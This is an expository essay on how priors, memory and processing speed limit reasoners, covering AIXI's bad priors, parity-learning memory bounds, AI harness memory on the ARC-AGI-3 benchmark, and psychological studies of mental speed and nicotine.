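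For prediction, the choice of language matters little in the long run. An interpreter is a program that lets a computer using one language run programs written in another. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, changing the language lengthens any description by at most 100 bits and adds at most 100 bits to a forecaster's total loss. But at 0.1 bits per observation, making up 100 bits can take up to 1,000 additional observations, so an unlucky choice of language can matter a lot to a reasoner with little data.

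For an agent that acts, there is no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computation, and showed that a bad enough prior can make it follow almost any rule of behavior. They call their construction the dogmatic prior. It gives a probability of 50% to a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but never gives another reward once the agent disobeys. All the ordinary hypotheses keep their usual proportions but share a much smaller probability, say 0.5%. (The theory allows a prior to leave some probability unassigned.)

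As long as the agent obeys, the threatening hypothesis and the ordinary ones predict exactly the same observations, so the evidence never favors either and the agent stays about 99% sure that disobedience would be disastrous. If rewards range from 0 to 1, disobeying has an expected value of at most about 0.01, so the agent obeys any rule from which it expects more than that. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and a rule that gets only every third digit right. The agent would follow the rule indefinitely and average one third of a point per digit, less than the one half it would average by tossing a coin.

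A forecaster whose guesses had no effect on events would soon recover from the same prior. That prior gives the ordinary hypotheses 1/200 of their usual probability, which adds at most 7.6 bits to the forecaster's total loss, the same as losing an extra 0.1 bits on each of about 76 observations. The agent, by contrast, never recovers because it never makes the observation that would correct it.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence uses the same kind of prior, so it has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter prove that for any rule of behavior a computer can follow, including doing nothing, one can choose a universal prior that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

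They accept that their bad priors are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language, and a 2010 attempt, based on how easily different languages can simulate one another, had no solution. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary priors trap agents, and an agent that cares only about its next reward can't be trapped when its task is prediction. Making the agent explore more also helps, although the known method requires it to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward.

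### Learning a prior from related problems

A useful prior usually comes from experience with similar problems. The simplest way to get one, as Hutter describes it, is to use the posterior from everything learned so far as the prior for the next question. Hierarchical Bayesian inference extends this to problems that are related but not identical. It estimates the answer to each problem together with how much the answers vary between problems.

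Suppose a doctor has records from 50 clinics. The share of feverish patients who have a certain infection averages 15% and differs little between clinics, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A new clinic opens, and 4 of its first 10 feverish patients have the infection. If the clinics' rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown percentages, the records from the old clinics count as much as

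s = 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.03² − 1 ≈ 141 patients

from the new one. The best estimate for the new clinic is then (0.15 × 141 + 4) / (141 + 10), or about 17%, instead of the 40% that its own patients suggest.

The estimate of 17% is much better if the new clinic resembles the others, but the learned prior makes the estimate worse if the clinic serves a region where the true rate is 40%. After seeing 100 patients there, 40 of them infected, the doctor would still estimate only 25%. The prior replaces about 141 observations at the new clinic with a large number from other clinics, so it helps only to the extent that the clinics are alike.

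Meta-learning gets a similar result by training a system on many tasks until it can learn a new one from a few examples. The system's parameters come to hold the knowledge that a statistician would write down as a prior. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. Each sequence had its own random table, with one row per symbol giving the probabilities of what came after it. The network received the table with some rows missing and had to estimate each missing row from what had followed that symbol earlier in the sequence. Each symbol appears about 64 times in a full sequence.

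When one to seven rows were missing, the network's final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that reads the visible rows and estimates the others. During training, it learned to read the table before it learned to estimate. The program that generated the sequences never estimated anything, so the network learned a method that its data source didn't use. But all the tables came from the same random process, so this experiment shows a learned prior under favorable conditions, as does the case of the clinic that resembles the others.

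A network's design also acts as a prior. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of convolutional networks, which examine an image through a small sliding window. This builds in the assumption that an object is still the same object when it moves a few pixels to the left. The post argues that such assumptions are a form of knowledge that a designer or a learning process had to produce.

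Evolution may have given people such a prior. A commenter on the post noted that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which suggests that infants start with fairly little knowledge and that engineers might one day build something comparable into a machine. The post's author replied that a body needs more than its DNA to develop, so the true amount may be larger, but found the figure surprisingly low.

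### A superintelligence and a falling apple

In his short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) took an extreme position on how little data a good reasoner needs. Humanity in the story has an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. The bits form a picture of an unfamiliar world. Another picture arrives ten years later, and then a third. With a decade to think about each frame, scientists work out much of that world's physics from the first few.

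Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence that followed Bayes' rule and watched a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration. The superintelligence would be considering the theory, though as "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that it might even guess the theory from a single frame of a bent blade of grass.

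In a detailed 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that the frames would make Newton's theory highly probable and Einstein's fairly probable. The main objection is that too many other laws fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by an attraction between masses, the reasoner has to assume an invisible object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture.

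The apples provide almost no evidence that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In empty space, that force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The reply gives a tenth of that distance, apparently because it miscalculates the acceleration. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

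The webcam also could not show how gravity changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall, a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre changes by about 3 parts in ten million, while one that weakens with the cube changes by about 5. Astronomers favored Einstein's theory over Newton's because of much more precise measurements, such as those of a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the Sun.

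Counting bits shows how little the frames contribute. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a fall of one metre. If the camera locates the apple to within a millimetre, each measurement favors the correct theory by about

(10⁻⁶)² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits,

even if the reasoner already knows everything else about the fall. Gaining a single bit would take more than a trillion independent measurements. A video contains millions of bits, but almost none of them bear on this question.

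Yudkowsky accepts the principle behind this calculation. He writes that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that we can't learn about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. He thinks people badly underestimate how far the theoretical limit exceeds human performance, and he may be right about many kinds of data.

The dispute depends largely on what it means to consider a hypothesis. A Bayesian with unlimited computation gives some probability to every computable theory before it sees anything, so it considers general relativity even without seeing an apple. If the claim is that the frames would make general relativity probable, the physicist's objections refute it. The claim could still mean that a superintelligence someone could actually build would think of the theory very early. Yudkowsky supports this by pointing out that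 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the necessary geometry before Einstein had a use for it. Riemann's work is good evidence that thought can produce a theory's ingredients without the relevant observations, but it is poor evidence about three frames, because Riemann and Einstein both built on centuries of mathematics and physics.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects that even if the frames contained enough information, a reasoner would have to build its conclusions one after another, and could skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already had. It argues that a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is a contradiction. The post compares the problem to finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities. A map contains enough information to determine the route, but no known method is guaranteed to find it in a practical time in every case.

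The argument shows that learning takes some minimum number of steps, but not that the number is large. According to the post, the number might be small, and nobody has defined the problem of discovering gravity precisely enough to count the steps. A commenter raised AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level from the rules alone. It rediscovered centuries of chess theory in what the commenter remembered as an afternoon. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of practice games, which fits the post's claim that learning takes many steps, but a fast computer got through them quickly.

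### What more computation still adds

AlphaZero could learn without outside data because the rules of chess determine the best move in every position. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that the rules and the learning program are short, while the trained network takes up megabytes.

Data can also contain information that takes computation to extract, as an encrypted message does for an eavesdropper without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that counts only the information a given class of methods can use. By that measure, decryption creates information, and the paper concludes that the data-processing inequality fails. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the original inequality still holds because processing creates no new information, though it can make existing information more usable.

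Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows what computation can add and what it can't. They took a row of 32 cells, each on or off at random, and updated it four times by a rule in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbors. They gave a transformer the starting row with h cells missing and had it predict the final row, one cell at a time. Blind guessing would give a loss of 32 bits. No method can have an expected loss below h bits, because the visible cells contain no information about the missing ones.

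With enough training, the network's loss fell to h bits and stayed there. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. One would expect this if the network tried every way of filling in the missing cells and discarded those that conflicted with the part of the final row it had already seen.

A reasoner can also use computation to find hypotheses it hadn't thought of. In theory, a Bayesian starts with a complete list of hypotheses, but a real reasoner has to search for each one, and a theory that never occurs to it might as well have a prior of zero. If it looks for theories after seeing the data, it has to guard against inventing one that fits those data but not new data. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story guard against this by showing new students only the first 32 rows of a picture and testing the students' models on the other 224.

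A reasoner that can act can also use computation to choose the most informative observation. Suppose one connection in a chain of 1,024 is broken, and a test can show whether the current reaches a given point. Checking the connections one by one yields about 0.01 bits from the first test and takes about 500 tests on average. Testing the middle of the remaining section each time yields one bit per test and finds the fault in 10 tests. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, since each test supplies new data.

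## What does a shortage of memory cost, and can speed make up for it?

The Bayesian reasoners described so far remember their whole posterior. For some problems, storing the posterior takes far more memory than storing any single observation or the final answer. A reasoner without that much memory may need an impossible amount of data.

### A lamp with a hundred switches

Suppose some switches in a row of 100 are connected to a lamp, which is on whenever an odd number of the connected switches are on. Somebody keeps setting all the switches at random. An observer sees each setting and whether the lamp is on, and has to work out which switches are connected. Computer scientists call this parity learning, and the answer is a hidden string of n bits, where n is 100 in this example.

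There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10³⁰. The log₂(1/w) bound implies that an ideal forecaster loses at most 100 bits before it knows the string, and each useful observation supplies one bit. A reasoner with enough memory can therefore find the string from slightly more than 100 observations. It can use Gaussian elimination, the school method of combining equations until the unknowns cancel, which requires storing up to 100 equations of 101 bits each.

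A reasoner with very little memory can hold one candidate string at a time and check it against new observations. A wrong candidate predicts the lamp correctly half the time, so ruling it out takes about two observations on average. The reasoner typically has to go through half of the candidates, which takes about 10³⁰ observations, or 40 trillion years at a billion observations a second.

Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that no method combines the advantages of both. Any method that uses less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with n. He also describes intermediate methods, which give the middle rows of this table for 100 switches:

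| Method | Memory | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elimination | 10,100 bits | about 102 |
| Elimination that leaves out predictable entries | about 2,550 bits | about 200 |
| The same, starting with observations in which 25 chosen switches are off | about 1,440 bits | about 5 billion |
| One candidate at a time | just over 100 bits | about 10³⁰ |

Saving about 1,100 bits in the third row multiplies the observations by about 25 million.

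The table shows what known methods require, not what Raz proved to be necessary. For 100 switches, his memory threshold is only 400 bits. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, restate his theorem as saying that a reasoner with less memory than the threshold needs at least 2^(n/25) observations for n switches. For 100 switches, that is only 16 observations. The bound is much stronger for larger problems. With 10,000 switches, a reasoner with less than half a megabyte of memory would need at least 2⁴⁰⁰ observations, or about 10¹²⁰.

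The exact posterior is simple, since every string that fits the observations is equally probable. But after 50 useful observations, the remaining strings could form any of about 2²⁵⁵⁰ sets, so recording which one takes about 2,550 bits. An approximate posterior might take fewer, but Raz's theorem implies that no summary far below n² bits is good enough when n is large.

*Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) outlines the reason. For any one memory state that amounts to knowing a good deal about the string, a random observation brings the learner closer to it only with a probability that shrinks exponentially with n. Reaching that state takes a number of such steps proportional to n, so the chance of ever getting there shrinks exponentially with n². A memory well below n² bits has too few states for these chances to add up to a realistic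 chance of reaching any of them.

Faster computation alone doesn't make up for a shortage of memory. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2017) proves its bounds for a learner with unlimited computational power, restricting only its memory and the number of examples it sees. A faster machine helps only if it also receives observations faster, and even then the candidate method needs twice the speed for each added switch.

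Garg and colleagues also extended the result beyond parity to learning low-degree polynomials, error-correcting codes, decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Each of these problems has many possible answers, and almost any two answers agree on about half of all observations. The result holds even if the learner only has to predict slightly better than chance. For some of these problems, though, the memory requirement is lower than n².

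A good prior can replace the missing memory. If the observer knows that exactly three of the 100 switches are connected, only 161,700 candidates remain. Checking them one at a time takes about 160,000 observations and very little memory.

### Searching with few notes

Similar limits apply to optimisation, the kind of calculation used to train neural networks. Suppose a program is searching for a small region of radius ε inside a ball with d dimensions, and after each wrong guess it receives a direction in which the region lies. Cutting-plane methods keep a record of what all these answers have ruled out. They need about d ln(1/ε) guesses and d² ln(1/ε) bits of memory. Gradient descent, which moves a little in the latest direction and discards the earlier ones, needs only about d ln(1/ε) bits but 1/ε² guesses. With 1,000 dimensions and a radius of one millionth, and ignoring constant factors,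 cutting-plane methods need 14,000 guesses and 14 million bits, while gradient descent needs a trillion guesses and 14,000 bits.

According to Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*, an earlier proof shows that no method with as little memory as gradient descent can do substantially better at moderate accuracy. A better method exists for extremely small regions, but they prove that with so little memory the number of guesses must still grow almost exponentially with a power of d. Their proof holds even with unlimited computation between guesses.

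The loss can be much smaller. In *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization*, Menart, Nikolov and Shamir (2026) studied the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in d dimensions. A method that makes no random choices and has slightly less than d² bits of memory needs at least roughly d^(4/3) queries, instead of roughly d. With a million dimensions, that is at least about 100 times as many.

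These results describe the worst case, in which the answers to the program's guesses are as unhelpful as the rules allow. Yu and Blanchard note that gradient descent is still the dominant method in practice because cutting-plane methods use so much computation and memory per guess. Gradient descent's success suggests that practical problems are usually easier than those in the proofs.

### A memory with only a few states

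A very small memory can also limit a reasoner that only has to choose between two hypotheses. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, imagined one that receives an endless stream of independent observations but whose memory can be in only S different states. After each observation it moves between states by a fixed rule, and each state stands for one of the two answers. Let γ be the largest likelihood ratio that any observation can have, divided by the smallest. If the hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the long-run chance of error can't be lower than

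1 / (γ^((S−1)/2) + 1).

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. A head favors the first hypothesis by a ratio of 1.5 and a tail favors the second by the same ratio, so γ is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The lowest possible error is 40% with two memory states, 5.5% with eight and 0.23% with sixteen. If a reasoner keeps a full count, its error falls below 5.5% after about 60 flips. With only eight states, its error never falls below that, no matter how many flips it sees or how fast it thinks. A little more memory greatly reduces this systematic error, since each extra bit roughly squares it. With five bits, or 32 states, the error is about three in a million.

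The best rule arranges the states in a line from "surely the first" to "surely the second". The reasoner moves one place toward a side only when it sees the strongest kind of evidence for that side. At the ends of the line, where it is least likely to be wrong, it uses a random draw to decide whether to respond to strong contrary evidence, and usually doesn't.

The rule ignores weak evidence because the reasoner has few states to move between and has time to wait for strong evidence. Suppose a doctor sees many results that favor one diagnosis by a ratio of 1.1, and occasionally one that favors it by a ratio of 10. With four states, the doctor can bring the error close to 0.1% by responding only to the strong results, but can't get it below 43% by responding only to the weak ones. Only the most extreme ratios appear in the formula, so using the weak results as well would not lower the limit.

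Waiting is risky if the data may run out. The economist Andrea Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied a reasoner who has a fixed probability of having to decide after each signal. When that probability is small enough, the best rule still responds only to the most informative signal in each direction. She shows that such a rule can produce what looks like confirmation bias. A reasoner at one end of the line of memory states rarely moves in response to contrary evidence, so two reasoners who see the same signals in different orders can disagree. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends Hellman and Cover's analysis to data that an adversary can influence.

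### Where an AI model keeps what it knows

A language model's weights, the numerical settings fixed by training, hold what it learned. Its context window holds the text it can use at one time. Software around the model, called a harness, can save notes elsewhere and return them to the context window later.

A model trained on less data must store more information about that data in its weights, so it needs more memory. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved this for several simple classification problems in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. To be accurate, a learner with only a few examples, each described by d numbers, must retain on the order of d bits about them. This amount falls as the number of examples grows.

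Recent experiments with ARC-AGI-3 kept the weights fixed and changed what the model could carry forward. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores well by finishing them in few actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model still saw its moves and brief notes, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest part was removed. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of removing the oldest part, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it fits. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

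In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested a newer OpenAI model on games it had not made public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% on its Standard harness, in which the model chooses which notes to keep. On the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction, the best score was 99.9%. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

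| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the maximum level, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, still a large gap.

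More reasoning made up for part of the loss. On the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points. But as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better on the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. The Standard runs also cost more at every effort level, so if cost is a rough guide to computation, the model used more computation there and still scored lower. OpenAI's plausible explanation, based on its own tests, is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before every move.

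Memory may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so the Standard harness also puts Astra in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to work from its own notes might lose much less. The Provider Adapter harness adds both retained reasoning and compaction, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. A cleaner experiment would train a model to rely on notes and then vary only the permitted length of those notes.

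A better model can also store more information in the same amount of memory. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote unusually dense notes, using its own algebra-like shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves. Shorthand fits more information into a fixed number of characters, so better compression may explain part of the improvement, though the two models differ in many other ways.

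Other harnesses mix memory with new methods. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. In a separate test by ARC Prize, Astra could save notes and run its own code. For a maze game, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. A program that searches a maze supplies computation and a method as well as storage, so success with such tools is weak evidence of what memory alone contributes.

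### Does outside storage remove the limit?

External storage largely removes the memory shortage in the lamp problem. In Raz's theorem, memory includes anything the learner can write down and read back, and 10,100 bits is less than 1.3 kilobytes. Even with a million switches, the equations would take up about 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The remaining obstacle is the computation needed to solve them.

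An archive of past observations is much less useful if the reasoner can read it but not write on it. Lyu and colleagues proved that a learner who reads the same examples any fixed number of times still needs memory of order n² or exponentially many examples. For three readings, the proof guarantees a memory requirement of only n² divided by a multiple of 10⁵⁴, so the theorem describes how the requirement grows, not how much memory a practical problem needs.

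Speed begins to replace memory when the examples are reread enough times. Lyu and colleagues describe a method that reads the examples q times and needs memory proportional to n²/log q, so squaring the number of readings halves the memory. If the number of readings can grow roughly as n^(log n), memory proportional to n is enough. For 100 switches, n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10¹³, far below 10³⁰.

An outside clock can sometimes make up for a reasoner's shortage of memory. Berg and colleagues report that Hellman and Cover's reasoner needs only three states to bring its error as close to zero as anyone likes, if it can consult a clock that isn't counted as part of its memory. In an early version with four states, the reasoner watches for unbroken runs of heads or tails and changes its guess only when it sees a complete one. The clock sets how long the next run must be, and this length slowly grows,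 so that misleading runs eventually stop occurring. But the clock has to count without end, so this setup still needs memory outside the reasoner.

A reasoner can also be limited by how much it can pass to its notes at a time. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, a 2026 paper, considers a learner that tries options in batches and carries only W bits from one batch to the next. Over B batches, it can carry forward at most B × W bits about which options are good. Choosing well among 1,000 options requires on the order of 1,000 bits, so with notes of 100 bits the learner needs on the order of ten batches, however fast it thinks. It must also decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. Astra, running on the Standard harness, also had to choose what to put in its notes, and anything it left out was unavailable when a later level required it.

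## Are people limited by processing speed or by how they approximate?

For more than a century, psychologists have measured reaction times, partly to find out whether people who react faster are also more intelligent. If raw computation limits human intelligence, people who process information faster should reason better, and anything that speeds up their processing should help. If approximation quality is the limit, strategy and practice should matter more, and people's mistakes should depend on what they have practised.

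### Do quick people score higher on intelligence tests?

Researchers usually measure mental speed with tasks so easy that anybody could do them given enough time, such as pressing whichever of four buttons matches a signal. Almost all such measures correlate moderately with general intelligence, according to *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed …* reports that the link seems to get stronger as the speed task gets more complex. The link also varies with age, according to Der and Deary (2017), who compared 2,196 people from three representative groups in the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 and 69, in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*.

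A moderate correlation leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. If the correlation is 0.3, for example, speed accounts for 9% of the variation in test scores. People who are faster than about 84% of the population would then score only four or five IQ points above average.

The correlation between processing speed and intelligence also does not show that speed causes intelligence. Fast processing might help a person finish a step of reasoning before the earlier steps fade from working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind while they think. On another view, working memory is the main basis of reasoning ability. Both explanations could be true, because processing new information and rehearsing what is already in memory may compete for the same time, so a faster person could remember more. Some other property of the brain might also make some people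 both faster and more intelligent.

Part of the correlation between processing speed and reasoning scores may come from the tests. Many studies set a time limit on reasoning tests, which rewards fast workers whether or not they reason better. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, notes that scores on a timed reasoning test seem to combine reasoning with processing speed, and that they correlate more strongly with other timed measures than with untimed ones.

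### Speeding people up with nicotine

An experiment can get closer to the cause by making the same people faster. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, did this with nicotine, which the participants absorbed through the skin. Each of 47 people took part with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had received. In the speed task, participants memorised a short list and then decided as quickly as possible whether a new item was on it. The researchers also recorded the P3, an electrical response of the brain that typically appears about a third of a second after a stimulus. They gave the statistics in *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the experiment:

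| Measure | F(1,43) | p | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 5.29 | .026 | 8% |
| Delay before the P3 | 7.32 | .010 | 12% |
| Intelligence test score | 3.25 | .078 | 5% |

Nicotine shortened reaction times and the delay before the P3, but the difference in test scores was not significant at the usual threshold of p < .05. Schubert and colleagues concluded that their results contradict the theory that greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that structural properties of the brain affect both.

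The conclusion seems too strong. Measured by the share of variation explained, the difference in test scores was more than half as large as the difference in reaction times. The direction of the difference also matters, but the two abstracts don't give it, and an F statistic is the same whether scores rise or fall. If scores fell with nicotine, the participants got faster and, if anything, did worse, which would be real evidence against the theory. If scores rose, the data fit the theory and its denial about equally well. If a person's scores in two sessions correlate at 0.8, which is plausible for a good test, the difference was about 2.5 IQ points, and the 95% confidence interval for a rise would run from roughly zero to five points.

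The theory predicts a much smaller effect than this experiment could reliably detect. If the correlation of 0.3 is entirely causal and nicotine speeds people up by a fifth of a standard deviation, scores should rise by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.9 IQ points. With 47 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about four points. Detecting 0.9 points with the same reliability would take about 870 people.

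In 1994, Stough, Mangan and colleagues reasoned that nicotine should raise IQ scores because it speeds up elementary processing, which correlates with IQ. They used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which participants choose the missing pattern in a grid. *Smoking and Raven IQ* reported significantly higher scores in a session with smoking than in one without.

People know whether they have just smoked, so this comparison is much easier to bias than one between nicotine and a placebo absorbed through the skin. Beliefs about nicotine can also change reaction speed, though not consistently. *The Influence of Placebo Effect on Craving and Cognitive Performance*, a review, describes an experiment in which being told they were getting nicotine made women who smoked react faster and women who didn't smoke react more slowly. A later experiment by Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1995), in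 *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed*, added a sham-smoking condition. Participants needed less time to take in a briefly shown figure after a real cigarette than after a sham one, which makes it less likely that the act of smoking alone explains the gain in speed. But that experiment measured perception, so it doesn't settle the question about test scores.

Warburton and Arnall (1994), in *Improvements in performance without nicotine withdrawal*, found no evidence of a difference in performance between non-smokers and smokers who had gone ten hours without a cigarette. At least on their tests, this counts against the idea that smoking improves smokers' performance only by relieving withdrawal.

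Other research gives little reason to expect nicotine to improve healthy people's reasoning. Heishman, Taylor and Henningfield (1994), in *Nicotine and Smoking*, reviewed 101 studies and found that nicotine improved finger tapping and motor responses in tests of attention, but its effects on thinking were unreliable. *Insights into Pharmacological Activities of Nicotine and 6-Hydroxy-L-nicotine, a Bacterial Nicotine Derivative* describes a more recent experiment with 22 young occasional smokers, in which smoking had no effect on attention, working memory or visuospatial reasoning. An experiment that small could have detected only a large effect.

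Heishman and colleagues' finding also raises the possibility that nicotine mostly speeds up finger movements. The P3 results make this less likely for Schubert's participants, since the brain response came earlier too. But a slightly earlier response in a simple memory task is a very small change in raw computation compared with the thousandfold speed-ups in thought experiments about faster minds. The nicotine studies give some reason to doubt that a small speed-up greatly improves reasoning, but they can't show whether a large speed-up would.

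### Taking longer over hard problems

A person can also get more raw computation by thinking for longer. John Raven's test was meant to let people do this. Its designers compared imposing a time limit to asking athletes to show how high they can jump but making them start with the lowest bar. Some participants in Gonthier's laboratory have spent over an hour on the test, trying to solve every problem.

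Gonthier's review found that people who do well on such tests tend to be slower overall, even though they are faster on simple speed tasks. They adjust their pace to the problem, spending much longer on difficult ones. Quick answers are more likely to be right on easy problems, but this relationship weakens on harder ones and reverses in some studies. In an unpublished eye-tracking study of 159 people, those who looked at a problem for longer did better.

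These findings fit the idea that hard problems need more operations, but they don't prove that the extra time caused the success. People who see how to make progress have a reason to keep going, and others may sensibly give up. A better method could therefore lead to both the long response times and the right answers.

Gonthier's own experiment varied the time pressure. Even when the limit left everyone enough time to finish at a leisurely pace, participants hurried from the first problem onward. Their accuracy fell by 0.35 standard deviations, equivalent to about five points on an IQ scale. They were also less accurate than participants without time pressure who had spent the same time on a problem, so the lost time can't account for the whole decline.

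Part of the explanation seems to be that people switched to a worse method. A good method is to work out what the missing pattern must look like before looking for it among the answers. A quicker one is to check each answer and reject those that look wrong. Participants under time pressure used good strategies less and felt less confident. Anxiety may also have contributed.

It is hard to vary time and method separately in people, because a person with less time chooses a different way of thinking. In the experiment, time pressure shortened the response times of high-ability participants most, but it didn't lower their measured ability more than anyone else's. It may therefore be too simple to say that clever people need time more than others do.

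### When one guess is enough

Reasoners who can't do every calculation have to decide which ones are worth doing. Resource-rational analysis is a method for working out which way of thinking would serve a person best, given limited time and computation, and comparing it with what people do.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) uses this approach to explain why human thinking looks so different from that of machines. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every position of the Rubik's cube, but these solutions have little pattern and amount to a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet and has intermediate goals such as completing one side. Griffiths argues that people need such subgoals only because their computation is limited, since a reasoner with enough computation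 could plan all the way to the end.

Two of the limits he describes have little to do with speed. A lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and a faster brain would not by itself add more, so people need good priors to learn from little data. By comparison, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. People also can't copy what they know from one brain to another, so they depend on language, teaching and institutions.

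When computation is limited, it is sometimes best to do very little of it. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) start from a puzzle in earlier experiments. When people had to predict, for instance, the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer was close to the median of the correct posterior, but the spread of their answers matched the spread of the posterior. Each person seemed to have drawn one or a few possibilities at random from the right distribution. In another experiment, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories. Their average choices closely matched a Bayesian model that weighed every possible rule, but each person behaved as if they had picked one or a few rules and stuck to them.

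Vul and colleagues asked how much a person loses by deciding this way. Suppose that somebody has to choose between two options, such as a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. They imagine k possible states of the traffic, drawn from the correct posterior, and take the route that is better in most of them. If the better route has a probability p of being right, and all values of p from 50% to 100% are equally common, the average chance of choosing correctly is

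(3k + 5) / (4k + 8), for any odd number k.

The chance of a right choice is 67% with one imagined state and 70% with three, compared with 75% for a perfect Bayesian. More thinking also leaves less time for other choices. In the next table, each imagined state takes one second, a right choice earns a point and a wrong one loses a point.

| Imagined states | Correct choices | Points per hour if acting takes 5 seconds | Points per hour if acting takes 100 seconds |
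|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 200 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 180 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 73% | 117 | 15.0 |
| 101 | 75% | 17 | 8.9 |

Vul and colleagues calculated that, with these payoffs, imagining a single state is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as imagining one. Imagining states only until one option is far enough ahead gives nearly the same result.

The same arithmetic shows how much faster thinking or a better method would help such a person. If acting takes five seconds and the person thinks ten times faster, they do best by imagining about seven states, and earn 281 points an hour instead of 200. With infinitely fast thinking, they would earn 360. If they instead kept their old speed but found a method that always identifies the more probable option in one second, they would earn 300 points an hour. To match that with the old method, they would have to think about 20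 times faster. In this task, then, speed and a better method can substitute for each other at a moderate rate.

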